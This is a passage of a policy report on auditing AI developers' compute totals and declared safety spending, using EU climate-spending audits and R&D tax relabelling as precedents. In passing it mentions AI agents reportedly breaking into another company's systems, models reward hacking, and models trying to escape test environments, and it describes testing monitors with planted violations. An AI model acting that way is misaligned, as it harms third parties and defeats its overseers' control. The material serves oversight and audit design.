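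Most of the overhead comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in an order that varies slightly, which changes the rounding and therefore the hashes. Forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same percentages to a $100 million training run of a 405-billion-parameter model, and add 0.5 to 1.5 percent for calculating the hashes. They estimate that checking the proofs would add a fraction of a percent.

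A measurement on eight chips is weak evidence about a cluster of 16,000. Some ways of dividing a large model between chips would add further overhead until someone writes new software for them. The proposal also requires network taps that do not yet exist in the necessary form. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters. Backpropagation is the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's parameters. If such a proof is infeasible, they would have to redesign the method. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

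The first version would cover only pre-training of dense models in a single data center. It would exclude mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and reinforcement learning, a later training stage that uses a growing share of compute. For the invented developer, it could confirm the 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP of the main run but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's rule also counts. It also could not detect a separate run on chips without taps. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the proposal. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to use "if and when they mature".

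### Why experts disagree about feasibility

The UN board reports that experts disagree widely about hardware verification between states. Optimists think reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Funders have not yet tested the optimists' claim. The research grants that Baker and colleagues list for 2024 and 2025 total at most about $14 million, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a small group of engineers in August 2026.

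The disagreement is partly about whom the system has to withstand. Harack has a cooperative company in mind when he says existing technology is good enough to start with. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the report his article builds on, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to cheat, and that the auditor's government is trying to steal their secrets.

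They also want to verify different things. Cankaya expects a FLOP total to be of little use to rival states because it would not show whether one of them was secretly using AI for a banned purpose, so he wants evidence that identifies every workload. An auditor who only has to confirm a training total needs much less evidence and can tolerate some error.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that rules on AI development can be verified, but Amodo works on verification tools and would benefit from more support for them. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the tools are not ready. He thinks countries that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites to check compliance.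 That seems right for a treaty between rivals, and the more optimistic accounts don't contradict it.

### What a domestic auditor could use now

A domestic auditor has an easier job than a government checking a rival's chips, because the developer, chip maker, cloud provider and electricity supplier are unlikely to all be conspiring. Baker and colleagues note that an auditor who trusted the counters inside the chips would not need external sensors to estimate compute. A company's auditor can often trust those counters, especially if a cloud provider collects the readings, though a government checking a rival may not be able to.

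| Evidence | Domestic audit | Agreement between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud customer records | Usable now, with legal access | Useful, but the other state's companies may lie |
| Electricity bills and meters | Usable now as a check on chip-hours | Needs meters that both sides trust |
| Satellite images | Usable now to check for large sites | Usable now without the other side's consent |
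| Site inspections | Usable now by contract or law | Possible once both sides agree on access |
| Network taps | Probably more than the job requires | Needs development and testing |
| Signed records from chips | Worth piloting with cloud providers | Current chips are not secure enough |
| Cryptographic proofs | Not ready | Not ready |

Like Dean and Larsen, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report a breakdown of their compute by purpose and that outside auditors verify it. Electricity bills and sales records could confirm the total, but breaking it down by purpose would still require job logs or other evidence of what the chips were doing.

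For the invented developer's main run, an auditor could get the number of chips from the seller, confirm the 28.8 million chip-hours with the electricity supplier, and check the 40 percent utilisation against the cloud provider's counters. These figures give 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP without relying on the developer's logs. The auditor would have strong evidence for the amount of computation at that site, but would still need the job's code or output to show that it all went into one model. The evidence for other sites would be weaker, because it would depend on how completely the sellers' records covered the market.

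## What counts as safety spending, and can a declared figure be confirmed?

The invented developer also declared that it spent 18 percent of its research budget on safety. An auditor could trace every payment behind that figure and still not know whether it is right. The accounts record what the developer paid for, but someone has to decide which payments were for safety work. Depending on that decision, the same accounts, with no false entries, could give a share of 7 percent or 32 percent.

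### One budget, three shares

The developer's research budget for the year was $1,000 million. It covers all its models, so it pays for more computing than the 100 million chip-hours in the earlier reconciliation. Six items in the budget could arguably count as safety spending.

| Item | Cost ($ million) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 40 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
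| Safety testing | 30 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Monitoring compute | 60 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Security | 50 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training that makes models both safer and more useful | 120 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Policy | 20 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| **Total** | **320** | **70** | **180** | **320** |
| **Share of the research budget** | | **7%** | **18%** | **32%** |

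Even under the narrow definition, people can disagree about what counts as safety spending. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, and companies later used it to turn language models into commercial chatbots. Someone classifying that work would probably have called it safety research at the start, but might have called it product development five years later.

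The middle definition adds monitoring and security. Monitoring can catch a model that tries to break out of its test environment, but it can also catch customer fraud, which any online business has to watch for. Security spending also serves mixed purposes. In November 2026 Anthropic announced highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the clusters should make it harder to steal both the models and the company's underlying technology. Some of that spending could protect the public from the dangers of a stolen model, but some might mainly protect Anthropic's profits by keeping its training methods secret.

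The broad definition includes the largest and most disputed item, the $120 million for training that makes models both safer and more useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several examples, such as training models to be honest about their limitations and to avoid reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A model that does this is harder to control and writes worse software, so OpenAI would have commercial reasons to fix the problem even if it didn't care about safety. The broad definition also counts policy staff, who may study how to regulate AI but may also lobby against a safety law.

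These cases could be settled by counting only what the developer would not have spent anyway for commercial or legal reasons. This comes closest to measuring how much a company gives up for safety, which is what most readers want to know, but an auditor cannot observe what the company would otherwise have done. It is more practical to classify each project by the main purpose the developer recorded when approving the money. The developer could also split the cost of mixed projects. Counting half of the $120 million would raise the middle share from 18 to 24 percent, but the auditor would have to judge whether half was right.

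### What the share is a share of

The percentage also depends on the total used. Suppose the $110 million for monitoring and security came from an operations budget instead of the research budget. If the developer still divided its $180 million of safety spending by the $1,000 million research budget, the total would leave out part of that spending. Adding the $110 million to the total lowers the share from 18 percent to 16.2 percent.

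The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in compute or money, because safety research may need many people and relatively few chips. If $500 million of the research budget pays for compute, and alignment research and safety testing use $20 million of that, the narrow share is 4 percent of compute but 7 percent of money. Both figures are correct, but a developer that can choose its unit each year will probably choose the one that gives the higher share.

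Developers that share chips between teams also have to set an internal price for them. At $2 a chip-hour, the $60 million for monitoring is 30 million chip-hours. If the developer charged those hours at $4, the rate it might pay for short-term capacity, and all other hours at $2, the reported cost of monitoring would be $120 million. The middle share would rise to 22.6 percent without any additional monitoring.

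### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced an alignment team and pledged to give it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured, over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

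As the company grew, the pledged compute would become a smaller share of its total. Suppose a company could use 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its capacity each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. The team would receive 80 units, or 5.3 percent of that total, if the pledge meant 20 units a year, but only 1.3 percent if it meant 20 units altogether.

The pledge also set no schedule within its four years, which run until July 2027. In 2024 an auditor could have reported how little compute the team had received, but could not have concluded from that alone that OpenAI had broken its promise. To judge the pledge at the end, the auditor would need a list of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whether OpenAI counted chips on order, and a rule for whether alignment work by other teams counts.

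### Statements from 2026

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing. It said the system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) accurately reports the figure as compute added to the work being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* does too, but its next sentence refers to dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to the task.

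Those are very different amounts. If the monitored work uses 10 of every 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds 2 more, or about 2 percent of the new total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 chip-hours, or a sixth of the total. OpenAI listed the kinds of work it monitors but not how much compute they use, so outsiders cannot convert its figure into a share of the company's compute. OpenAI had also monitored its riskiest work before and did not publish how much compute that took, so the increase in monitoring could be smaller than the reported figure.

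Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a broader figure in a September interview with MIT Technology Review. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The summary does not give safety work's earlier share, so the relative size of the increase is unclear. The shift would have doubled or tripled a share of 5 percent, but increased a share of 20 percent by only a quarter to a half. Because the figure includes monitoring, adding it to the August estimate would count some of the same compute twice.

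Companies also describe safety efforts in terms of staff. news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* relays a newspaper report that OpenAI took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. Depending on whether the engineers moved for a week or a year, that could be one of the smallest of these commitments or the largest. Closing security gaps counts as safety only under the middle and broad definitions.

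On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links the transfers to the extra six weeks. If 100 people move for only six weeks, they contribute about 12 person-years, compared with 100 if they stay for a year. To calculate the share of staff working on safety, an auditor would also need Anthropic's total headcount and the number already working on safety. Anthropic's estimate that safety used 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July could serve as a baseline if the company repeated the measurement with the same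 labels.

Some claims include no number to check. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, quoted by thezvi in August, said "We've shifted a lot of compute". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. An auditor could not confirm or refute either statement without first asking the speaker what he meant.

Developers have good reasons to make such claims. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward companies for responsible practices, which leads other companies to adopt the same practices. Investors may also reward such practices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its November delay. One day's share price is weak evidence of what investors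 think about safety, and they may have had other reasons to buy. But if these groups reward safety claims they cannot check, they may reward an exaggerated claim as much as an honest one.

### What records can confirm

Most safety-spending declarations combine a fact that ordinary records can confirm with a judgment about what the work was for.

| Claim | Records that can confirm it | What remains to be judged |
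|---|---|---|
| The developer paid $40 million for alignment research | Payroll, invoices, bank statements | Whether the projects were alignment research |
| It moved 100 employees to safety teams | Staff lists, contracts, time records | Whether their new work reduces risk |
| It used 30 million chip-hours for monitoring | Scheduler logs, cloud bills, the monitoring software's output | Whether the monitoring served safety or ordinary business needs |

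Even the parts of a declared figure that can be confirmed take some work to check. Researchers often split their week between projects, and time sheets filled in from memory at the end of the year are not very reliable. An employee who has officially joined the monitoring team may spend months finishing an old training project. To test a claim that staff have transferred, an auditor could compare staff lists from before and after the announced move, then check code and meeting records for a sample of those employees to see whether their work had changed.

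Judging what the work was for is harder. An auditor could measure how much competent people disagree by having two reviewers classify a sample of projects separately. If one counted the invented developer's $120 million of mixed training as safety spending and the other did not, they would put safety's share of spending at 30 percent and 18 percent. An error of $9 million would be material if the threshold were 5 percent of the declared $180 million. The $120 million disagreement is about 13 times that, and checking more invoices would not reduce it.

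### Checks without an opinion

Agreed-upon procedures avoid this problem because the auditor reports only what each check found. For the invented developer, the procedures could be:

1. Compare the $180 million with the amounts labelled as safety in the company's accounts.
2. Select 60 payments, giving larger ones a greater chance of selection, and trace each to an invoice or payroll record.
3. Check when the developer applied each safety label, and list any that it added or changed after the work began.
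4. Compare the staff charged to safety projects with the teams that the staff records show them in.
5. Recalculate the share.

The auditor might report that 57 of the 60 payments matched their records, and that the developer had relabelled three projects, worth $14 million, as safety in the last week of the year. Readers could then decide how much these findings matter. An accounting firm could accept this job while refusing to give an opinion, because it would not have to decide whether the three projects were really safety work.

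This would be a reasonable first step for most developers, particularly if they also published a short description of every large project. But the developer usually helps choose the procedures, so it could omit the check that would embarrass it. Without the third procedure, for example, nobody would learn about the late relabelling. A regulator or investor who plans to rely on the report should therefore help choose the procedures too.

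### Criteria for an opinion

To give an opinion, an auditor would need precise rules for classifying and pricing the work. A draft might read as follows.

1. *Safety work* is work whose main purpose is to reduce the risk that an AI model causes serious harm. The developer records this purpose, with reasons, before the work begins.
2. Alignment research, testing for dangerous behavior, monitoring for such behavior, and securing models against theft or escape all count if they meet the first rule. Policy, legal and marketing work does not count.
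3. Training that also makes a model more useful to customers does not count. The developer reports its cost on a separate line.
4. The total is all research spending in the period, including every cost that the developer counts as safety.
5. All compute is priced at the average amount the developer paid per chip-hour for that type of chip, whatever the chips were used for.
6. Staff costs follow time records that employees complete at least once a month.
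7. Idle chips and revenue lost through delays do not count.
8. The declaration covers a full financial year and gives the previous year's figure under the same rules. If a label or rule changes, the developer recalculates both years.

The seventh rule deals with the cost of pauses. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Scripps News quotes Amodei's description of "costly delays" at Anthropic. A company that accepts such costs may be making a greater sacrifice than one that hires a few more safety researchers. But if the invented developer left its 20,000 chips idle for two weeks, it could add $13.4 million, or 1.3 percentage points, to its declared safety spending without doing any safety work. It would be clearer to report the length and cost of a pause separately from safety spending.

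Under these rules, the developer could replace its original claim with this one: "Of the $1,000 million we spent on research this year, $180 million (18 percent) paid for safety work as defined in the attached criteria. A further $120 million paid for training that made our models both safer and more useful." An auditor could plausibly give limited assurance on that statement. Reasonable assurance would probably have to wait until several auditors had applied the rules and reached consistent results.

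The rules still depend on the word "main". A developer can write a safety justification for almost any project if money depends on it, and a purpose recorded in advance shows only what the developer said. The auditor can look for conflicting evidence, such as a planning document in which the developer justifies the same project by the customers it will attract.

### How companies classify research for tax relief

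Tax authorities have long dealt with a similar problem. Many governments reduce the taxes of companies that do research, and the companies decide which of their projects qualify. The legal definitions of research are more settled than any definition of AI safety, but companies still often misapply them.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), checked a random sample of about 500 claims for research and development tax reliefs for 2020–21. In its 2023 report on the reliefs, it estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7 percent of their cost, or £1.13 billion. The rate was 24.4 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.6 percent in the one used mainly by large companies. HMRC's previous estimates, which did not rely on random checks, were below 5 percent.

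These figures include honest mistakes and errors unrelated to the definition of research, so they do not measure deliberate relabelling. They still suggest that auditors should choose some projects at random instead of checking only those that look suspicious.

A Chinese tax cut provides more direct evidence of relabelling. Companies could pay tax at 15 percent instead of 25 percent if they spent more than 3, 4 or 6 percent of their sales on research, depending on their size. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues studied the companies' tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). Many companies reported research spending just above their threshold, and those companies also reported unusually low administrative costs, as one would expect if some of them had relabelled office expenses as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted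 for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

A minimum level of safety spending could also tempt developers to relabel other research as safety. If a law required developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in a different form, the invented developer would fall just short, at 32 percent under the broad definition. It could comply by relabelling $13.4 million of its other research. But the Chinese study also found that much of the reported increase in research was real, so a minimum might still raise actual safety spending, though the declared increase would probably overstate the real one.

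The comparison could err in either direction. Tax relief pays companies directly, so they may have more reason to exaggerate than an AI developer that gains only a better reputation. But tax authorities can demand records and impose penalties for false claims, while nobody currently checks what developers say they spend on safety.

### Estimating the share from publications

Outsiders can also try to estimate a company's priorities from what it publishes. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that began in 2023. Finke had a Google language model estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then sorted the items into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to each company's safety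 share over time.

The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, because people concerned about AI risk generally regard Anthropic as the most safety-focused of the three. But the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and Finke called the link between the measurement and the real question "dubious".

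Readers raised objections that would matter even with more data. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety articles only on a separate alignment website, which the study did not search. This omission could explain some or all of Anthropic's decline, and Finke agreed that a second version should include those articles. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share.

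The most serious objection is that companies publish safety research much more readily than research that would help their competitors build better models. Suppose a company has 7 safety projects and 93 others, and publishes 6 of the safety projects and 9 of the others. Safety then makes up 40 percent of its publications but 7 percent of its projects. The company could raise safety's share of its publications further by keeping more of its other work secret.

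Finke suggests using research papers instead of blog posts and weighting each by its number of authors. That would be better, since a short post would no longer count as much as a year's work by 20 people. But monitoring and security, which account for $110 million of the invented developer's $180 million, produce few publications. A publication count may help an auditor decide which projects to ask about, but it cannot confirm the share.

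### One label, two benefits

If a counting rule exempts work done only to reduce risks, labeling work as safety makes a developer look smaller to regulators and more responsible to the public.

Suppose $20 million of the invented developer's $120 million in mixed-training spending went to compute for the declared model. At $2 a chip-hour, that is 10 million chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the broad counting rule, this compute belongs in the total because the training also made the model more useful. If the developer labels the whole $120 million as safety work, its declared safety share rises from 18 to 30 percent, and its compute total falls from 1.015 × 10^26 to 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

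Relabelling just enough compute to bring the total below 10^26 would involve about $2.1 million of spending at the same price and raise the safety share by 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the safety spending would probably consider this immaterial, but one checking the compute total would have to treat it as decisive.

The European Commission's counting rule creates a milder version of this incentive, because a developer could gain by describing a mixed project as a purely diagnostic test. The auditor would need to check whether the results were used in training, for example by searching the training data for the test questions and the model's answers.

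Casper and colleagues suggest that an exemption could cover work such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They acknowledge that "safetywashing", or presenting other work as safety work, makes it hard to tell the two apart.

Requiring the developer to use the same labels in both declarations would make contradictions easier to find, but it would not remove the incentive to mislabel work, because the false label helps the developer in both. A better rule would count doubtful work towards the compute total and leave it out of the safety share. The developer would then have to show that a project had no commercial purpose before excluding it from the compute total or including it in the safety share.

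## Can an audit show whether safety spending achieved anything?

An auditor who accepts that the invented developer spent $180 million on safety still doesn't know whether the money did any good. Performance auditors, who ask that question, can usually find out whether the money reached the safety teams and whether anyone acted on the teams' findings. It is harder to show that the models became safer, and very hard to say by how much.

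### How a performance audit proceeds

The auditor begins by choosing a question narrow enough to answer from documents and interviews, such as whether safety testing changed any release decision this year. A broader question, such as whether the developer's safety work is effective, could occupy a team for years.

The auditor then sets the criteria. For release decisions, one criterion could be that the person who approves a release receives every serious test result beforehand. The auditor can take criteria from the law, the developer's own safety framework or practice at similar companies. Discussing them with the developer early, as INTOSAI's standard requires, lets the two sides argue about them before either knows the findings.

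Next, the auditor traces the spending from inputs to outputs to outcomes. Inputs are the staff, chips and cash. Outputs are what the teams produced with them, such as tests, papers and monitoring software. Outcomes are the effects, such as models behaving deceptively toward users less often. The evidence gets weaker at each step. A payroll record is close to proof that a researcher was paid, but a fall in deceptive behavior can have several causes.

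The auditor shows the developer a draft before publishing. The developer can correct mistakes and explain decisions that look worse in writing than they were, but the auditor decides what to change. The final report recommends improvements, preferably with deadlines, so that someone can later check whether the developer made them.

### The EU's climate spending

The closest precedent is an audit of EU climate spending. The EU committed to spending at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and in June 2021 the European Commission reported meeting the target, with €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), a performance audit, concluded that the Commission had overstated the amount by at least €72 billion and that the real share was around 13 percent, or €144 billion.

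The Commission both spent the money and decided which spending counted toward climate goals, just as a developer does when it declares its safety spending. It gave each type of spending a coefficient of 100, 40 or 0 percent, depending on whether it expected a significant, moderate or insignificant contribution to those goals. A €10 million project with a coefficient of 40 percent counted as €4 million of climate spending.

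The auditors kept these three coefficients and checked whether the Commission had chosen the right one each time. They examined every program that accounted for more than 2 percent of the reported total, using published research, their own earlier audits and checks on individual projects. They called the resulting amounts indicative.

| Part of the budget | Reported as climate spending (€ billion) | Overstated by at least (€ billion) | Main problem |
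|---|---|---|---|
| Rural development | 57.7 | 41.6 | Coefficients too high for payments with weak links to climate |
| Direct payments to farmers | 45.5 | 17.5 | Environmental conditions on the payments had a negligible effect |
| Regional development and cohesion funds | 50.9 | 0.7 | Some biomass and gas projects |
| Connecting Europe Facility (transport and energy links) | 21.0 | 10.9 | Coefficients too high for rail and electricity |
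| Other programs | 40.9 | 1.8 | National money counted as EU money; weak links in some research projects |
| **Total** | **216.0** | **72.5** | |

Some of these corrections rest on firmer evidence than others. The Commission had counted €4.8 billion for village renewal and basic rural services as climate spending, but the auditors sampled 17 such projects and found that ten were local roads and only two had a link to climate action. The evidence on rail was less clear. The Commission had counted rail projects at 100 percent in one program and similar ones at 40 percent in another. It could have removed the inconsistency by raising the lower figure, so to justify lowering the higher one, the auditors also cited research that a new line may take from five years to several decades to offset the emissions from building it.

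The Commission had also changed its method in a way that helped it reach the target. When the auditors earlier asked it to correct the rural development coefficients, it replied that the method had to stay stable during the budget period. Yet it retroactively applied the next period's coefficients to the Connecting Europe Facility, which raised that program's reported climate spending from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the overall share would have been about 19 percent, just short of the target.

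The auditors also found that the Commission had no system for monitoring climate results. Farming supplied half of the reported climate spending, but farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. That alone doesn't prove the money achieved nothing, because emissions might otherwise have risen. But the auditors cited modelling in which EU farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower without direct payments, since farmers would keep fewer cattle. Higher emissions outside the EU would offset part of that reduction.

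So a single performance audit can test both a declared percentage and what the money achieved. In this case, the auditors could estimate the percentage, but their main finding about what the money achieved was that nobody had measured it.

### How the Commission replied

The Commission publicly rejected the finding. It put the share at 20.6 percent, slightly above its earlier figure, and called its method "solid and reliable", according to Climate Home News' *European Commission overreported climate spending by €72 billion, auditors find*. But it accepted most of the recommendations. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2022* (2022) welcomed this and broadly agreed with the Commission that the method "remains an approximation". An approximate method can be good enough to track a trend over several years, but it cannot show whether spending was just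 above or just below 20 percent.

The auditors recommended that the Commission base its farming figures on scientific evidence, treat similar projects alike, report spending that may harm the climate, and measure how the budget contributes to climate goals. They set deadlines in 2025 and 2026 but could not compel the Commission to act. In 2016 they had recommended a system for monitoring climate action as it was carried out, and the Commission had refused because of the paperwork for member states. The European Court of Auditors (2023) later wrote that its finding on farm spending also applied to the Commission's report for 2022, though an updated method would apply from 2023.

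Recommendations without legal force can still have an effect. The European Court of Auditors reports that the organizations it audits have implemented more than 75 percent of its recommendations fully or in most respects. That figure gives equal weight to small administrative fixes and major reforms, and the Court has found that organizations are more likely to implement recommendations they had accepted.

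In a more recent audit, the EU's auditors sampled individual projects, which may suit AI developers better than the climate audit's approach of mostly reassessing whole categories. They examined spending that countries had reported as eligible for EU green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. They estimated that seven countries had overstated their green spending by €5.5 billion, or 9.8 percent, according to Dnews' *EU Auditors Flag Overstated Green Spending in Greece’s Recovery Fund*. Dnews' *Ταμείο Ανάκαμψης* explains that they extrapolated this figure statistically from their sample. One Greek hotel renovation had been counted in full, at €2.4 million, although environmental protection was not its main purpose, and the auditors judged €1.44 million of this to be overstated. Checking a random sample of a developer's projects would likewise let auditors estimate how often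 its safety labels are wrong.

### Coefficients for safety spending

The same three coefficients could replace the all-or-nothing choice between safety and other work. For the invented developer, an auditor might count alignment research ($40 million) and safety testing ($30 million) in full, and policy work ($20 million) at zero. Monitoring, security and training that makes models both safer and more useful come to $230 million, which the auditor might count at 40 percent:

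40 + 30 + (0.4 × 230) = $162 million, or 16.2 percent of the research budget.

Coefficients account for projects that serve two purposes, but people can then dispute the coefficients. Counting monitoring in full would raise the share to 19.8 percent, while counting the mixed training at zero instead would lower it to 11.4 percent.

The EU's auditors reduced this problem by keeping the Commission's method, which made their criticism harder to dismiss but also limited it. They left €28 billion of farm payments in the total because those payments met the Commission's rules, even though their effect on emissions was "highly uncertain, but probably low", according to a study the Commission published. Removing that money would have cut the climate share to about 11 percent. An auditor who adopts a developer's definition of safety will probably understate the problem for the same reason.

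### Designing the audit

An audit of the invented developer could ask three questions.

| Question | Records | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Did the money and compute reach the safety teams? | Budgets, payroll, scheduler logs, refused or delayed requests for chips | Team leaders, finance staff, the people who allocate chips |
| Did the work change release or training decisions? | Dated test results, drafts of risk assessments, minutes of release meetings, changes to training plans | Researchers who raised concerns, the executive who approved the release, product managers, former staff |
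| Did the safeguards reduce measured failures? | Results of the same tests before and after, monitoring alerts, records of near misses | Monitoring staff, outside testers, engineers who work with the models daily |

By asking the first question, an auditor can find money that went to safety only on paper. Suppose the accounts charge the alignment and testing teams for 10 million chip-hours, worth $20 million, but the scheduler log shows that their jobs used only 7 million because another team borrowed the rest. The developer has overstated its safety spending by $6 million, and the share falls from 18 to 17.4 percent. The effect on the teams could be much larger than that small drop suggests. If the missing chips delayed a dangerous-capability test until after the release, the test came too late to influence the release. The auditor should therefore check when the teams received the chips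 as well as how many they received.

An auditor could list every finding that the safety teams rated as serious during the year and trace what happened to it. Suppose there were 40. The developer changed the model or its safeguards before release in 18 cases and after release in 9. Managers rejected 8 with written reasons, and nobody recorded a decision on the other 5. The auditor would examine the last two groups most closely, because they show how managers treat inconvenient results. The auditor would also need to check whether engineers had already planned any of the 18 changes, which an engineering plan dated before the safety finding would show.

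Interviews matter most here because minutes often record a meeting's decisions but not who objected. Former employees may speak more freely than current ones, but the developer would have to release them from any confidentiality agreements covering the subject.

The auditor could plant violations and count how many the safeguards catch. If the monitoring system caught 300 of 500 planted violations last year and 450 of a comparable 500 this year, its misses fell from 200 to 50. The auditor should write new test cases, because the developer may have adjusted its system to the old ones. The system may also catch a violation too late for staff to stop it. If staff stopped only 200 of the 450 before the model finished the harmful action, 300 of the 500 still went ahead.

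The auditor should also look for harmful side effects of safety spending. The EU's auditors criticized the Commission for tracking only the potential benefits of its spending. A developer could make a similar mistake if a new safeguard gave it the confidence to release a more dangerous model, because the overall risk could rise even if the safeguard worked well in every test.

Timing an audit is harder for AI than it was for the EU budget. The EU's auditors published their report 11 months after the Commission announced that it had met the target. An AI developer may replace its main model in that time. An audit would be more useful if the auditors followed one model from its first safety tests to its release and reported soon afterwards, even if that meant examining fewer projects.

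### When results are hard to measure

Serious incidents are rare, so an auditor learns little by counting them. Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and better safeguards would cut that to 10 percent. The safeguards would raise its chance of going five years without a serious incident from 33 percent to 59 percent. Five years without one are therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

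Auditors can count near misses instead, because there are more of them. But a developer that spends more on monitoring will notice more near misses, so its record may look worse as its safety improves. Planted violations avoid this problem, since the auditor knows how many there were. They show only how well the safeguards handle the failures that testers thought of, which may not include the worst ones.

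The auditor also can't compare the developer with an identical one that spent nothing on safety. For some safeguards, the auditor can instead run the same model on the same simulated tasks with the safeguard on and off. If the model tries to leave its test environment in 80 of 10,000 tasks without the safeguard and 20 with it, the safeguard probably caused the drop. This won't work for research that changes how the developer trains every model. Comparing a new model with the previous one is a poor substitute, because the new model is usually more capable and may fail in different ways.

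A developer that sets its own goals can choose easy ones, such as running a certain number of tests. The auditor can address this by assessing the developer against both its own goals and outside criteria, such as legal duties or best practice at other companies. Readers would then see whether the developer met its goals and whether those goals were worthwhile.

Good research often fails. If a developer funds ten alignment projects that each have a 20 percent chance of success, there is an 11 percent chance that none will succeed. An auditor who treated that outcome as waste would encourage the developer to fund only safe, minor projects. It is fairer to judge the decisions: whether the question mattered, whether the method could have answered it, whether managers stopped the project once it had clearly failed, and whether the team recorded what it learned. The auditor has to judge these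 decisions by what people knew at the time, so dated documents are very useful.

Judging decisions also helps when nobody can tell what caused an outcome. An auditor may never know whether delaying a release prevented an accident, but can establish that managers had the test results, understood them and responded reasonably. The main objection is that this rewards good paperwork. Developers will learn to write careful minutes, and a company with excellent procedures may still build a dangerous model. The auditor can reduce this risk by looking for decisions in which the developer gave something up, such as a cancelled launch, which are harder to fake than minutes. An auditor who has examined only decisions should still not claim that the models are safe.

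### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public comparison of companies' safety work is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

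The reviewers relied mainly on public information up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, company policies and test results. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

The index has advantages over an audit. It covers companies that might refuse to let an auditor in. The institute also carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can follow changes over time. Like a performance auditor, the index gives each company recommendations. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an interest in saying so, and his evidence was that more companies now take part.

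But the index doesn't measure the value of safety spending. Its indicators leave out the share of money or compute that goes to safety. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which may say something about the company's attitude but don't show what its safety teams achieved. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only their average grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

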